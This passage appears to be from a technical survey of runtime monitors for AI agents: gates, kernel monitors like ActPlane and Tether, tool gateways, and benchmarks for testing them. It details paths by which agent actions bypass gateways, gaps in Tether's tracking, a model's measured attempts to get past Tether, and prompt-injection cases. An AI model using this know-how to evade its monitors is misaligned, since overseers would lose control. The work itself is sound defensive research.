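Better memory allows a gate to enforce more policies, but some remain out of reach however much it remembers. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it violates a policy. Such a monitor observes only one run, and only the part that has already happened. It can therefore enforce a policy only if two conditions hold:

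- Whether a run violates the policy depends on that run alone.
- Every violation shows in a finite prefix, meaning the steps up to some point, and no later step can undo it.

A policy that meets both conditions is a safety property. The payee rule is one, because the violation is complete as soon as money goes to an unseen payee. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it rejects every message. This rule prevents a simple leak, but it would also stop the office assistant from sending its sales report after reading the notes.

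Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose the office assistant emails a stranger the words "The meeting is at three". If it would send the same message whatever the customer table contains, the message reveals nothing about the customers. But if it writes "three" only when a certain customer is in debt, the message reveals that debt. The two cases can produce identical runs, so a monitor can't distinguish them by watching a single run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no outside email after the assistant has read the customer table, but that also blocks harmless messages.

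Ray extends this analysis to gates for tool calls, which can't undo an action once it has taken effect. The gate must prevent every violation and never change a run that complies with the policy. Ray proves that a gate can do this for exactly those safety properties whose permitted prefixes it can recognise with the memory and facts available to it. The proof excludes the trivial policy that forbids every run. These properties include requiring a login before access, and sending nothing after the user has revoked permission.

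Like LeanGuard's guarantee, the proof assumes that the gate receives correct facts. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is a safety property, but enforcing it requires determining whether a message contains personal data. If a judge makes that decision and gets it wrong, the gate will still act on the wrong answer.

### Why "eventually" is beyond a gate

The policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the second condition. Suppose the office assistant pays Harbour Print and no confirmation has arrived after a day. The run hasn't violated the policy, because the confirmation could still come. The same is true after a week or a year, so no finite prefix of the run can show a violation.

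The gate still has to allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run where the confirmation would have followed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the run violates the policy and the gate can't take the money back. Giving the gate more memory doesn't help, because the right decision depends on whether the confirmation comes later.

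An operator can replace this policy with one that is easier to enforce, though the alternatives don't all give a gate the same power.

| Policy | When a violation shows | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | Never | It can't enforce the policy |
| Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours | At the deadline | It can detect a violation but can't make the confirmation arrive |
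| No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed | When the next payment runs | It can block the next payment |
| No payment without an earlier confirmation | When the payment runs | It can block the payment |

Schneider points out that a similar policy, that nobody should wait forever for a resource, becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time. But a monitor can't always enforce a safety property. In the second row, the violation occurs because time passes, and a gate has no call to block at that moment. The third policy limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. The fourth prevents even that, but it works only if the confirmation can come before the payment. It can therefore require an employee's approval, but not a supplier's receipt, which comes after the payment.

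A monitor with more power than to allow or block can enforce the original policy. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. For payments, an edit automaton would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a payment, and the monitor holds it back.
2. If the agent then produces the confirmation, the monitor releases the payment followed by the confirmation.
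3. If no confirmation ever comes, the payment never goes out.

In either case, no unconfirmed payment takes effect. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every reasonable policy in a class they call infinite renewal properties, which includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. A liveness property is a policy that any finite run can still satisfy if it continues in the right way. For example, "every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property because a missing confirmation can always arrive later.

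This extra power depends on being able to delay an action without changing its meaning. Some agent actions allow this, such as sending an email, which can wait in an outbox, or making a bank transfer, which can wait for a second signature. But an agent usually reads the result of one call before it chooses the next, so the software would have to report the payment as pending, and the agent might then act differently. If the monitor holds the payment until a confirmation arrives, and that confirmation is a receipt the supplier sends only after being paid, the payment will never go through.

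## Actions that the tool call does not show

A gate can apply rules to a tool call only if the call describes the action and reaches the gate. The call `transfer("Harbour Print", 900)` shows its effect. But if the office assistant could also run shell commands, `python build_report.py` would show only the name of a script, whose code could read any file or contact any website. An agent's software can also act through a channel that the monitor doesn't cover, where no rule applies.

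### Effects that a command's text leaves out

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often monitors miss such effects. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of coding projects, such as "run tests before committing", and had an agent produce 76 runs that obeyed the rules and 114 that broke them. Some violations were direct tool calls, some happened inside a script that the agent had written earlier, and some came from a command that looked unrelated. Three monitors that check tool calls detected 34 to 40 percent of the violations, but almost none of those that came from unrelated-looking commands. Their monitor, ActPlane, which works inside the operating system, detected 77.2 percent of the violations.

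This gap depends on the mix of violations. If the three kinds were equally common, a monitor that caught all the direct violations and no others would detect 33 percent, close to the tool-call monitors' results. Those monitors would detect a larger share of violations by an agent that rarely runs scripts. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three systems.

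ActPlane's advantage is that it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A monitor in the kernel can therefore check these operations no matter which program or script requests them. ActPlane also attaches labels to processes and files. For example, a process that reads a file of passwords takes on the file's label, and a rule can then stop that process from connecting to an outside site. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed recorded agent runs by 1.9 percent.

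ActPlane applies its rules while the command runs on the real system. If it blocks the command's fifth operation, the first four may already have changed something.

### Running the command in a disposable copy

Tether, a monitor from Google DeepMind, avoids most of this problem by trying out each command before its changes take effect. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe the process:

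1. Tether places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but all its changes go into the layer.
2. The command runs in this layer while Tether records its system calls. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the record into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, write, copy, delete and upload.
4. The monitor checks each abstract action against the policy. If it allows the action, it updates the labels that record how sensitive each file is.
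5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer.

Network requests are harder to undo. Tether decides whether to forward each one based on the actions recorded up to that point, so it can't take back a request it has already forwarded if the command later breaks a rule.

In the paper's example, an agent may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, for local checks and upload harmless status reports to GitHub, but it must not upload the inventory. The inventory is initially labeled Sensitive, and the reports are initially labeled Public. A simplified policy allows the agent to upload only Public files. The agent proposes three commands.

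| Command | System calls | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Open, read, connect, send | Upload | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Open, read, write | Copy | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Open, read, connect, send | Upload | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

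The first and third commands are identical. The different verdicts come from the label, which changed when the agent copied the inventory.

### How the labels spread

Tether keeps a label σ(f) for the contents of each file f, and one label T for everything that has entered the agent's context, meaning the text that the model reads. On a single scale, such as Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, three of the main updates are:

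read f: T becomes max(T, σ(f))

write to f: σ(f) becomes max(σ(f), T)

copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)

The full copy rule also accounts for a label on g's folder. The agent could repeat what it reads, so a read affects everything the agent writes afterwards. When the agent copies a file, the contents don't pass through the model, so the copy affects only the destination.

These updates work for any number of successive copies. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, each copy transfers the Sensitive label to the destination file, and the same rule denies the upload.

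A monitor that keeps a log of events instead of labels needs a separate pattern for each route. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an event-history monitor from Amazon Web Services. With m kinds of action that can copy data, covering chains of up to k steps takes this many patterns:

m + m² + … + mᵏ

Three kinds of action in chains of up to three steps give 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns. A single broad rule could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a status page that the agent had copied from a public template.

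### Why Tether over-estimates data flow

System calls show which files a process read and wrote, but not what it did with the data in between. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats `b.txt` as containing data from `a.txt`, even if the script wrote only the date. Determining the true flow is impossible in general, so Tether allows some false alarms to avoid missing real transfers.

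The problem is worse for the agent's own label, T. The fuller version of the upload rule checks max(T, σ(f)), so the result also depends on what the agent has read. Suppose the agent runs a local check that reads the inventory and prints only "OK". Tether counts the inventory as having entered the agent's context, T rises to Sensitive, and none of the 11 actions can lower it. From then on, the rule blocks every upload to GitHub, including harmless reports, even though the user in the example wanted to allow both local checks and harmless uploads. Sistla and colleagues note that the language could include an action that lowers a label, but their policy doesn't have one.

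In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs.

| Reason for the false alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected system file that the task didn't mention, for example while installing a package | 50 |
| A command read a sensitive file, for example during a search through every folder | 17 |
| The agent contacted a site that the task didn't mention | 7 |

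Only the 17 alarms about reads clearly come from over-estimated data flow. A search through every folder opens secret files even if it prints nothing from them, and Tether then treats their contents as known to the agent. The other 57 alarms come from the policy's limits on files and sites, and a request for the user's approval could replace the block. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so false alarms could be more common on unfamiliar tasks.

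### What Tether can't decide

Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the test, but the test covered only runs in which Tether could record and translate every action. Many runs did not meet this condition.

In some runs, the harm is in the content of a permitted change. An agent might insert malicious code into a file that it's supposed to edit. The system calls are the same as for a good edit, so no rule about data flow can tell the two apart. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2 percent of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of system administration, and 22.1 percent on LinuxArena, a benchmark of software engineering, require judging content, which no formal monitor can do. These appear to be percentages of the runs that the researchers could replay but that were outside Tether's scope, not of all runs. A language model would have to read the content and judge these cases, and it can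 make mistakes.

Other runs use background processes or databases, whose inner workings Tether doesn't yet track. Tether can detect and block these channels, which would stop a further 36.3 and 71.5 percent of runs on the two benchmarks. But blocking them would also stop harmless uses, so the agent couldn't complete a task that needs a database unless someone approved the access.

Tether's guarantees depend on a correct translation from system calls to abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy in the proof language Lean. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided the run starts without any there. The proofs begin with the abstract actions, so if the translation misses a copy, the file that receives the data keeps its old label and the proof offers no protection.

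The researchers tested the translation by generating tasks with a known data flow, carrying out each step by a randomly chosen method, and comparing Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed the gaps they found. The fixes worked on those tasks, but the translation may still have other gaps.

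### A gateway between the agent and its tools

Tether has to run on the same machine as the agent's commands. Many other monitors are gateways, which sit between the agent's software and its tool servers, the programs that provide tools. Every call sent through a gateway has to pass the gateway's rules before it reaches the server.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit contains a gateway of this type. Microsoft gives a short sample policy with four parts:

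- It allows tools on an approved list.
- It blocks tools on a forbidden list.
- It limits web requests to 100 a minute.
- It denies everything else.

The conditions in this sample refer only to tool names, so the operator would have to add any rules about arguments. Before the model reads a tool result, the gateway also removes any passwords, suspicious web addresses and text typical of prompt injection.

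In one example of the toolkit's scan of tool descriptions, a server offers a tool called `read_flie`, whose description contains an instruction to send files to a stranger. The scanner gives it a risk score of 85 out of 100, citing two injection phrases and a name that resembles `read_file`. Microsoft suggests hiding from the model any tool that scores above 30, and adjusting that threshold to the operator's situation.

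According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit's gateway denies a call if an error occurs during the check, but by default it allows every call if nobody has loaded a policy. A dashboard could then show an agent as "governed" even though no rule applied to it. The toolkit's logs record what the agent attempted and whether the gateway allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

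The toolkit also doesn't attach sensitivity labels to the content that an agent retrieves, so it can't detect when an agent copies a confidential document from a permitted search into a permitted Slack message. Microsoft recommends combining the toolkit with other safeguards, including operating system and network restrictions.

Operators can also combine gateways. *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) demonstrates a separate product, agentgateway, calling Microsoft's toolkit for policy decisions.

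### Fifteen paths to an effect

A gateway can't check an action that doesn't pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths, grouped into nine families, by which an agent's decision can take effect.

| Family | Number of paths | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | 2 | A tool works only in memory, or opens a file or connection itself |
| Separate processes | 2 | A command finishes before the call returns, or continues in the background |
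| Network connections | 2 | The software contacts a site directly, or through a helper on the same machine |
| Web tool servers | 1 | A tool call travels over HTTP, the standard web protocol |
| Local tool servers | 2 | A tool call uses one of two types of connection within the machine |
| Nested calls | 1 | One tool calls another tool server |
| Delegation | 1 | The agent hands work to another agent |
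| Deferred work | 1 | A scheduler or similar service runs a task later |
| Other channels | 3 | The software acts on the model's text without a tool call, sends a server another type of request, or answers a request from a server |

Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked if its path crosses a point where the monitor applies its policy. They count it as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks the path. If neither applies, the action bypasses the monitor. Some outcomes depend on the set-up. For example, a gateway can check a nested call only if the first tool sends that call through the gateway.

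They apply these definitions to eight placements, one of which has no monitor at all. The table counts the outcomes in their analysis.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for web tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
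| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system plus a gateway for web tool servers | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's software | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths bypass a monitor placed anywhere except the kernel: direct file and network operations by the agent's software, connections through a local helper, deferred work, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the agent. Even in the kernel, whether the monitor checks deferred work depends on the set-up. Gateways, which all five paths bypass, are still the largest group among the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified.

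They conclude that combining placements outside the kernel adds detail but not coverage. This is true for those five paths, but their own analysis shows that combining placements increases coverage of the others. A gateway for all tool servers leaves seven paths open when direct network access is blocked, and the agent software's permission system leaves nine. Each covers some paths that the other misses, so using both would leave only those five open.

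### Coverage against detail

A kernel monitor covers the most paths but provides the least information about each action. Suppose the office assistant pays Harbour Print $900 through a tool server. A gateway receives the tool's name, the recipient and the amount. The permission system in the agent's software receives these details and the session's history. The kernel monitor records that a process connected to the server, but not the message's contents or the tool's name. It could therefore block the connection, but it couldn't enforce a $500 limit per payment.

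The kernel monitor has the advantage instead when the assistant runs a script that deletes a folder. The gateway receives no call for the deletion, and the permission system may receive only the command that started the script. The kernel monitor records a system call for each deleted file, but it also records activity by unrelated programs on the same machine, which an operator has to separate from the assistant's.

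A kernel monitor also needs to tell whether an operation fits the user's task. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which compares system calls with the user's request. Argus uses fixed checks for common behaviour and semantic analysis for unclear cases. When it detects a violation, it stops only the process responsible and gives the agent feedback so that the agent can continue its task.

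Argus stopped an average of 74.1 percent of attacks on a benchmark that Kashyap and colleagues built from 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones. The rate ranged from 61.1 to 100 percent across four models. Access to system calls therefore does not guarantee the right decision.

### What the guardscope runs measured

Toyoda and colleagues also ran all eight placements with real software. Their test workload has 15 actions, of which seven are tool calls and eight are other operations, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. A program replays these actions in a fixed order without a language model, so every monitor is tested on the same sequence. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and the researchers compare its record with the monitor's log. Before each run, they check that the monitor blocks a forbidden action, because a monitor that hadn't finished starting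 could look like one with poor coverage.

The gateway in most of these runs was a module of Microsoft's toolkit. In its basic position, it checked only tool calls sent over the web. Blocking direct network access also prevented two network actions. The three placements inside the agent's software checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions.

By contrast, ActPlane, the kernel monitor in the test, checked seven of the eight operations that weren't tool calls. It missed the eighth, a network action, and all seven tool calls. According to the analysis, a monitor in the kernel can cover tool calls, so a monitor's position sets only an upper limit on its coverage. Its actual coverage depends on which system calls its software intercepts. A permission system and ActPlane together should cover 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination.

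The workload exercised only four of the 15 paths: web tool calls, one type of local tool call, direct operations by the agent's software, and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths, including four of the five that bypass every placement outside the kernel, are based on analysis alone.

A "checked" result also doesn't mean that the monitor made the right decision. A gateway with no policy loaded would let an agent leak the customer list, and the leak could still count as checked because it passed through the gateway.

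An operator can also block a path instead of monitoring it, as the network block did in these runs. This requires less information than judging each action, but it also stops legitimate uses of the path. Blocking the office assistant's direct network access does not interfere with its work if it needs only its tool servers. A coding agent that downloads software packages would need an exception, and a monitor would then have to check the traffic it allows.

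## How monitors are tested

Testers use three main designs to find out whether a monitor makes the right decisions.

| Design | What the tester does | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled single items | Gives the monitor separate calls or records labelled harmful or harmless | How well the monitor recognises harm in those items | What happens over a whole run |
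| Replay | Runs the monitor over recorded runs | Which runs it would have flagged, and at which step | What the agent would have done after a block |
| Closed-loop test | Runs the agent with the monitor in place | How many attacks and tasks succeed with the monitor | Whether other agents would react the same way |

The first two designs need few resources and let a tester give many monitors the same cases. A closed-loop test needs a working environment and many runs, because an agent may act differently each time.

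Different test designs can give quite different impressions of the same monitor. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to judge the actions of an agent that operates a desktop computer. On 324 actions that humans had labeled "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe", the model chose the correct label 79.9 percent of the time. *OSGuard* then ran the agent on 45 ordinary tasks that each offered an unsafe shortcut. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the agent could wrongly delete other browsing history too.

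| Outcome of the 45 tasks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes safely | 28 | 28 |
| Agent finishes but causes harm | 17 | 15 |
| Run ends after repeated blocks | – | 2 |

The monitor made one harmful run safe and stopped another harmful run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The agent's reactions to blocks don't fully explain the difference between the two tests. On the 58 labelled actions from these modified tasks, the monitor was right only about half the time, so its average on the full set overstated how well it would do on these tasks.

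### What four benchmarks record

AgentDojo can support both replay and closed-loop tests. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has data that the agent's tools can read and change, such as an inbox or an account balance. A security case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the first version paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

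40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

After each AgentDojo run, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model for this because text that misled the agent might also mislead the grader. They report how often agents complete tasks without an attack, how often they complete tasks under attack, and how often attacks succeed. AgentDojo includes about 36,700 recorded runs labeled with the results of these checks.

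*R-Judge* (2024) contains records of exchanges between a user, an agent and its environment. Human annotators labelled each record safe or unsafe and described the risk. *STAC* (2025) contains 483 attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking tool calls. Every chain was run in its environment to confirm that it works. The benchmark stores the harmful last call separately, so a tester can check whether a monitor flags that call given the earlier ones.

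Sankar and colleagues used tau2-bench, the successor to *τ-bench* (2024). *τ-bench* simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy. A task succeeds if the final database matches the correct one. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), tau2-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also call tools.

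| Benchmark | Recorded material | What the labels cover | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | About 36,700 runs | Attack success and task success | Yes |
| *R-Judge* | 571 records | Safe or unsafe | 270 |
| *STAC* | 483 chains | Every chain is an attack | None |
| *τ-bench* | 1,980 runs | Task success only | No attack labels |

The choice of tasks also affects which monitors do well. A monitor that rejected every instruction from outside content would score well on a benchmark where such instructions are always attacks. *StepGuard* therefore also used AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes helpful instructions from third parties.

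### What the recordings leave out

To check a rule such as "no deletion without approval in the past 24 hours", a monitor needs a record of approvals and times. Kekatos and colleagues examined whether three of these benchmarks contain the information needed to check such rules.

| Information | AgentDojo | *STAC* | *R-Judge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
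| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

Approvals are missing from AgentDojo because the user sends only one message, at the start of the run. Nobody can approve a payment the agent proposes later, so better software for reading the recordings wouldn't find any approvals. In *STAC*, users send several messages. A strict search of them found permission-granting language in 39 of the 483 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only three of those.

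For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched the 1,980 recorded runs of *τ-bench*, where company policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 runs (52.5 percent), the customer used words that grant permission before the change, always in reply to an agent message with no tool call. Approvals are therefore missing from the attack benchmarks because of how those benchmarks work, not because approvals are inherently hard to record.

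The 52.5 percent is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent changed nothing. The agent made a change in 1,756 runs (88.7 percent), and the search found an approval in 1,039 of those, or 59 percent. In the other 41 percent, either the agent went ahead without permission or the search missed the customer's wording. A customer's "yes" may also refer to something other than the change that followed, so finding one doesn't prove that the customer approved the change.

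*τ-bench* contains no attacks, so no detection rate is available for it. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most useful new benchmark would combine *τ-bench*'s conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

### A record with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. The table shows what those fields might contain when the office assistant pays an invoice from Harbour Print.

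| Field | Example entry | A question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 14:05 on 3 March | Is the approval less than 24 hours old? |
| `actor` | Office assistant | Did the agent or the user act? |
| `tool` | `transfer` | Which function ran? |
| `action` | Payment | Which rules apply? |
| `object` | Invoice 118 | Does the approval cover this invoice? |
| `recipient` | Harbour Print's account | Has the company paid this account before? |
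| `source` | Supplier record | Where did the account number come from? |
| `approval_id` | Confirmation 52 | Which approval permits the payment? |
| `session_id` | Session 7 | Was the supplier on file before this session? |
| `state_before` | Invoice unpaid | Was the payment still due? |
| `state_after` | Invoice paid | Did the payment take effect? |
| `trust_domain` | Company data | Could an outsider have written the source? |

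Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the software running a benchmark has all twelve facts when a tool is called, so recording them would take little effort. But an approval field stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

The list has no separate field for the amount, although the same paper proposes tying approvals to an exact payee and amount. It also omits whether an action is reversible, which the audit found missing from all three benchmarks. It has no field for the monitor's decision either, so a log of a closed-loop test would also need to record which calls the monitor blocked and what message it sent the agent.

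### Why replay can't settle the cost of blocking

The share of harmless runs that a monitor flags in a replay measures how often it would interrupt the agent, but not how many tasks would fail as a result. Suppose a monitor flags the office assistant's query for the whole customer table in a recorded run. The recording shows only what happened after the query went through. If the monitor had blocked the query, the assistant might have asked for sales totals instead and finished its report, looked for the same data in a file, or given up.

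Ray proves that better analysis of the recordings can't solve this problem. The proof compares two systems that take at most two steps, with a judge that gives every call the same score. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first call is harmful | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the second is harmful if the gate allows the first | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the second is harmful if the gate blocks the first | 0 | 50% |
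| Calls the gate must block to prevent all harm | The first | Both |
| Harmless calls blocked per run, on average | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |

Without a gate, the two systems produce identical recordings and receive identical scores from the judge. The gate has to block the first call in both, because the judge can't distinguish a harmful call from a harmless one, and the systems differ only after that block. Any method that used only the recordings and scores would give the same estimate for both systems, so it would be wrong about at least one of them. A tester who knows how the agent responds to blocks can calculate the gate's effect, but the tester has to learn this by running the agent with a gate or else assume it.

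### Rerunning AgentDojo with a gate

Ray then ran a small agent, Qwen2.5 7B, on 949 AgentDojo cases under attack, more than in the first version because the office setting now has 14 attacker goals instead of six. Ray tested two gates. In each, a judge scored every proposed call, and the gate dropped any call whose score reached a threshold. One gate used a judge with 3 billion parameters and a threshold of 0.5, and the other used a judge with 7 billion parameters and a threshold of 0.7.

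| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | .254 |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | .243 |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | .180 |

The stricter gate prevented 41 attacks, but the agent also completed about 70 fewer tasks. Much of that loss came from the office setting, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The gate blocked 85 percent of calls there, and task success fell from .264 to .163.

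A gate that blocks so many calls would stop most attacks even if it chose the calls at random. Suppose a random gate blocked the same share of calls in each setting, and the agent didn't retry. About 14 of the 45 attacks would still succeed if each depended on a single call, and about five would if each depended on two. Four attacks succeeded against the stricter gate, which is clearly better than 14 but about the same as five, so the result doesn't show how much the judge's choice of calls contributed. For the lighter gate, about 32 attacks would succeed under random blocking in the single-call case, close to the 30 that Ray observed.

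In a second experiment, Ray reran the 389 cases from the other three settings and compared the outcome of each case with and without a gate.

| Gate | Attack succeeds only without the gate | Attack succeeds only with the gate | Attack succeeds both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 34 | 5 | 4 |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 29 | 22 | 9 |

Blocking an action can change what the agent does next and lead it into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Ray takes the 5 and 22 attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof of this, but these counts don't prove it, because outcomes also vary between runs without a gate. On the same 389 cases, 45 ungated attacks succeeded in the first experiment and 38 in the second. Comparing two ungated runs case by case would show how many of the 5 and 22 to expect from this variation alone.

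### Runs that an intervention rescues or ruins

The same kind of paired comparison can show whether a monitor helps an agent complete its tasks. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent was about to fail. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. The predictions were accurate, with an AUC of 0.94 on recorded steps. Yet on questions that require several searches, the interventions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by about 26 percentage points or more, and GLM-4.7's by zero to four points.

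The effect depends on three rates:

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interventions help only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). Here p is the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89 percent of the time, with r at about 12 percent and d at about 56 percent. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, a gain of 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 household tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points. If the agent had failed only half the pilot tasks, the same r and d would have produced a loss of 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before installing a monitor.

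The pilot's estimate of d is less certain than its estimate of r because the agent failed 89 percent of its tasks, leaving few successes to ruin. An operator whose agent usually succeeds would see few failures and so need more tasks to estimate r.

A tester can also compare several responses from the same point in a run. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed a run up to a chosen step, checked that the replay matched the original, and tried each of three responses: letting the agent continue, handing the task to a stronger agent, or stopping. They found that a single risk score couldn't identify the right response. Among steps with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best 46 percent of the time and stopping was best 48 percent of the time, because by then the task often could no longer be saved.

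Zhang and colleagues used these results to train a controller that chooses among the three options. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger agent, it handed over 35 percent of tasks and 45 percent succeeded. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48 percent, and 37 percent succeeded. This method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. A simulated kitchen can do that, but a tester can't undo a real bank payment to try another option.

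Both studies aimed to prevent failed tasks, not harmful actions. A safety test can use the same comparisons, but it must count prevented harm and failed tasks separately, since an operator may accept some failed tasks to prevent a leak.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, examined how a monitor affects long tasks. They ran two open models on the 165 tasks of *τ-bench* using three designs, for 2,970 runs. In the plain design, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the model also wrote a plan and checked each proposed action before running it. One of these two gave the checking step the company's rules. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in a turn, the software ran the last version anyway. The table compares the plain design with the one that included the company's rules.

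| Model and tasks | Success within 10 turns, plain | Within 10 turns, with checks | Final success, plain | Final, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 20.3% | 19.4% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 14.7% | 14.0% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.9% | 1.7% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The checks slightly reduced success within the first 10 turns in all four rows, but the gap had closed by the end in three of them. In the fourth, GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, success kept rising until the limit of 30 turns but ended lower with the checks. The difference was about five runs in 150, well within the variation between repeated runs. The study therefore provides little evidence that checks reduce success over long tasks.

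The evidence for increased computation is much stronger. The designs with checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain design. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per run. Part of this increase comes from the planning step rather than from monitoring.

Sah and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeded without breaking a rule. This safe success rate was at most 5.3 percent in any setting, although they report that the checks intercepted up to 94.1 percent of rule-breaking proposals. They say the rate was low because agents couldn't find a permitted alternative after a block. As evidence, they report that GPT-OSS-20B completed only about 21 percent of airline tasks after an intervention when the checks included the company's rules. But the same model completed only 22.7 percent with no checks at all, so the low rate after a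 block mostly reflects a weak agent.

The 94.1 percent is also hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B's shop tasks, where a separate audit found invented or untraceable identifiers in 93.7 percent of runs. The two designs with checks had 188 and 157 interventions in 345 runs each, so at least 45 percent of those runs had no intervention, although nearly all broke a rule according to the audit. The checks and the audit probably used different definitions of a violation. A closed-loop test should use one definition for both, or report which violations the monitor was supposed to catch.

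### The score for flagging everything

A monitor that flags every case has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of harmful cases in the test, p. Its F1 is therefore:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

At p = 0.8, the formula gives 1.6 ÷ 1.8 = 0.89 for a monitor that makes no distinctions. The table shows the results for some of the test sets above.

| Test set | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | F1 for flagging everything |
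|---|---|---|---|
| *STAC* | 483 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Successful attacks and benign runs by GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 1,931 | 123 | 0.97 |
| NEXUS test plans | 103 | 25 | 0.89 |
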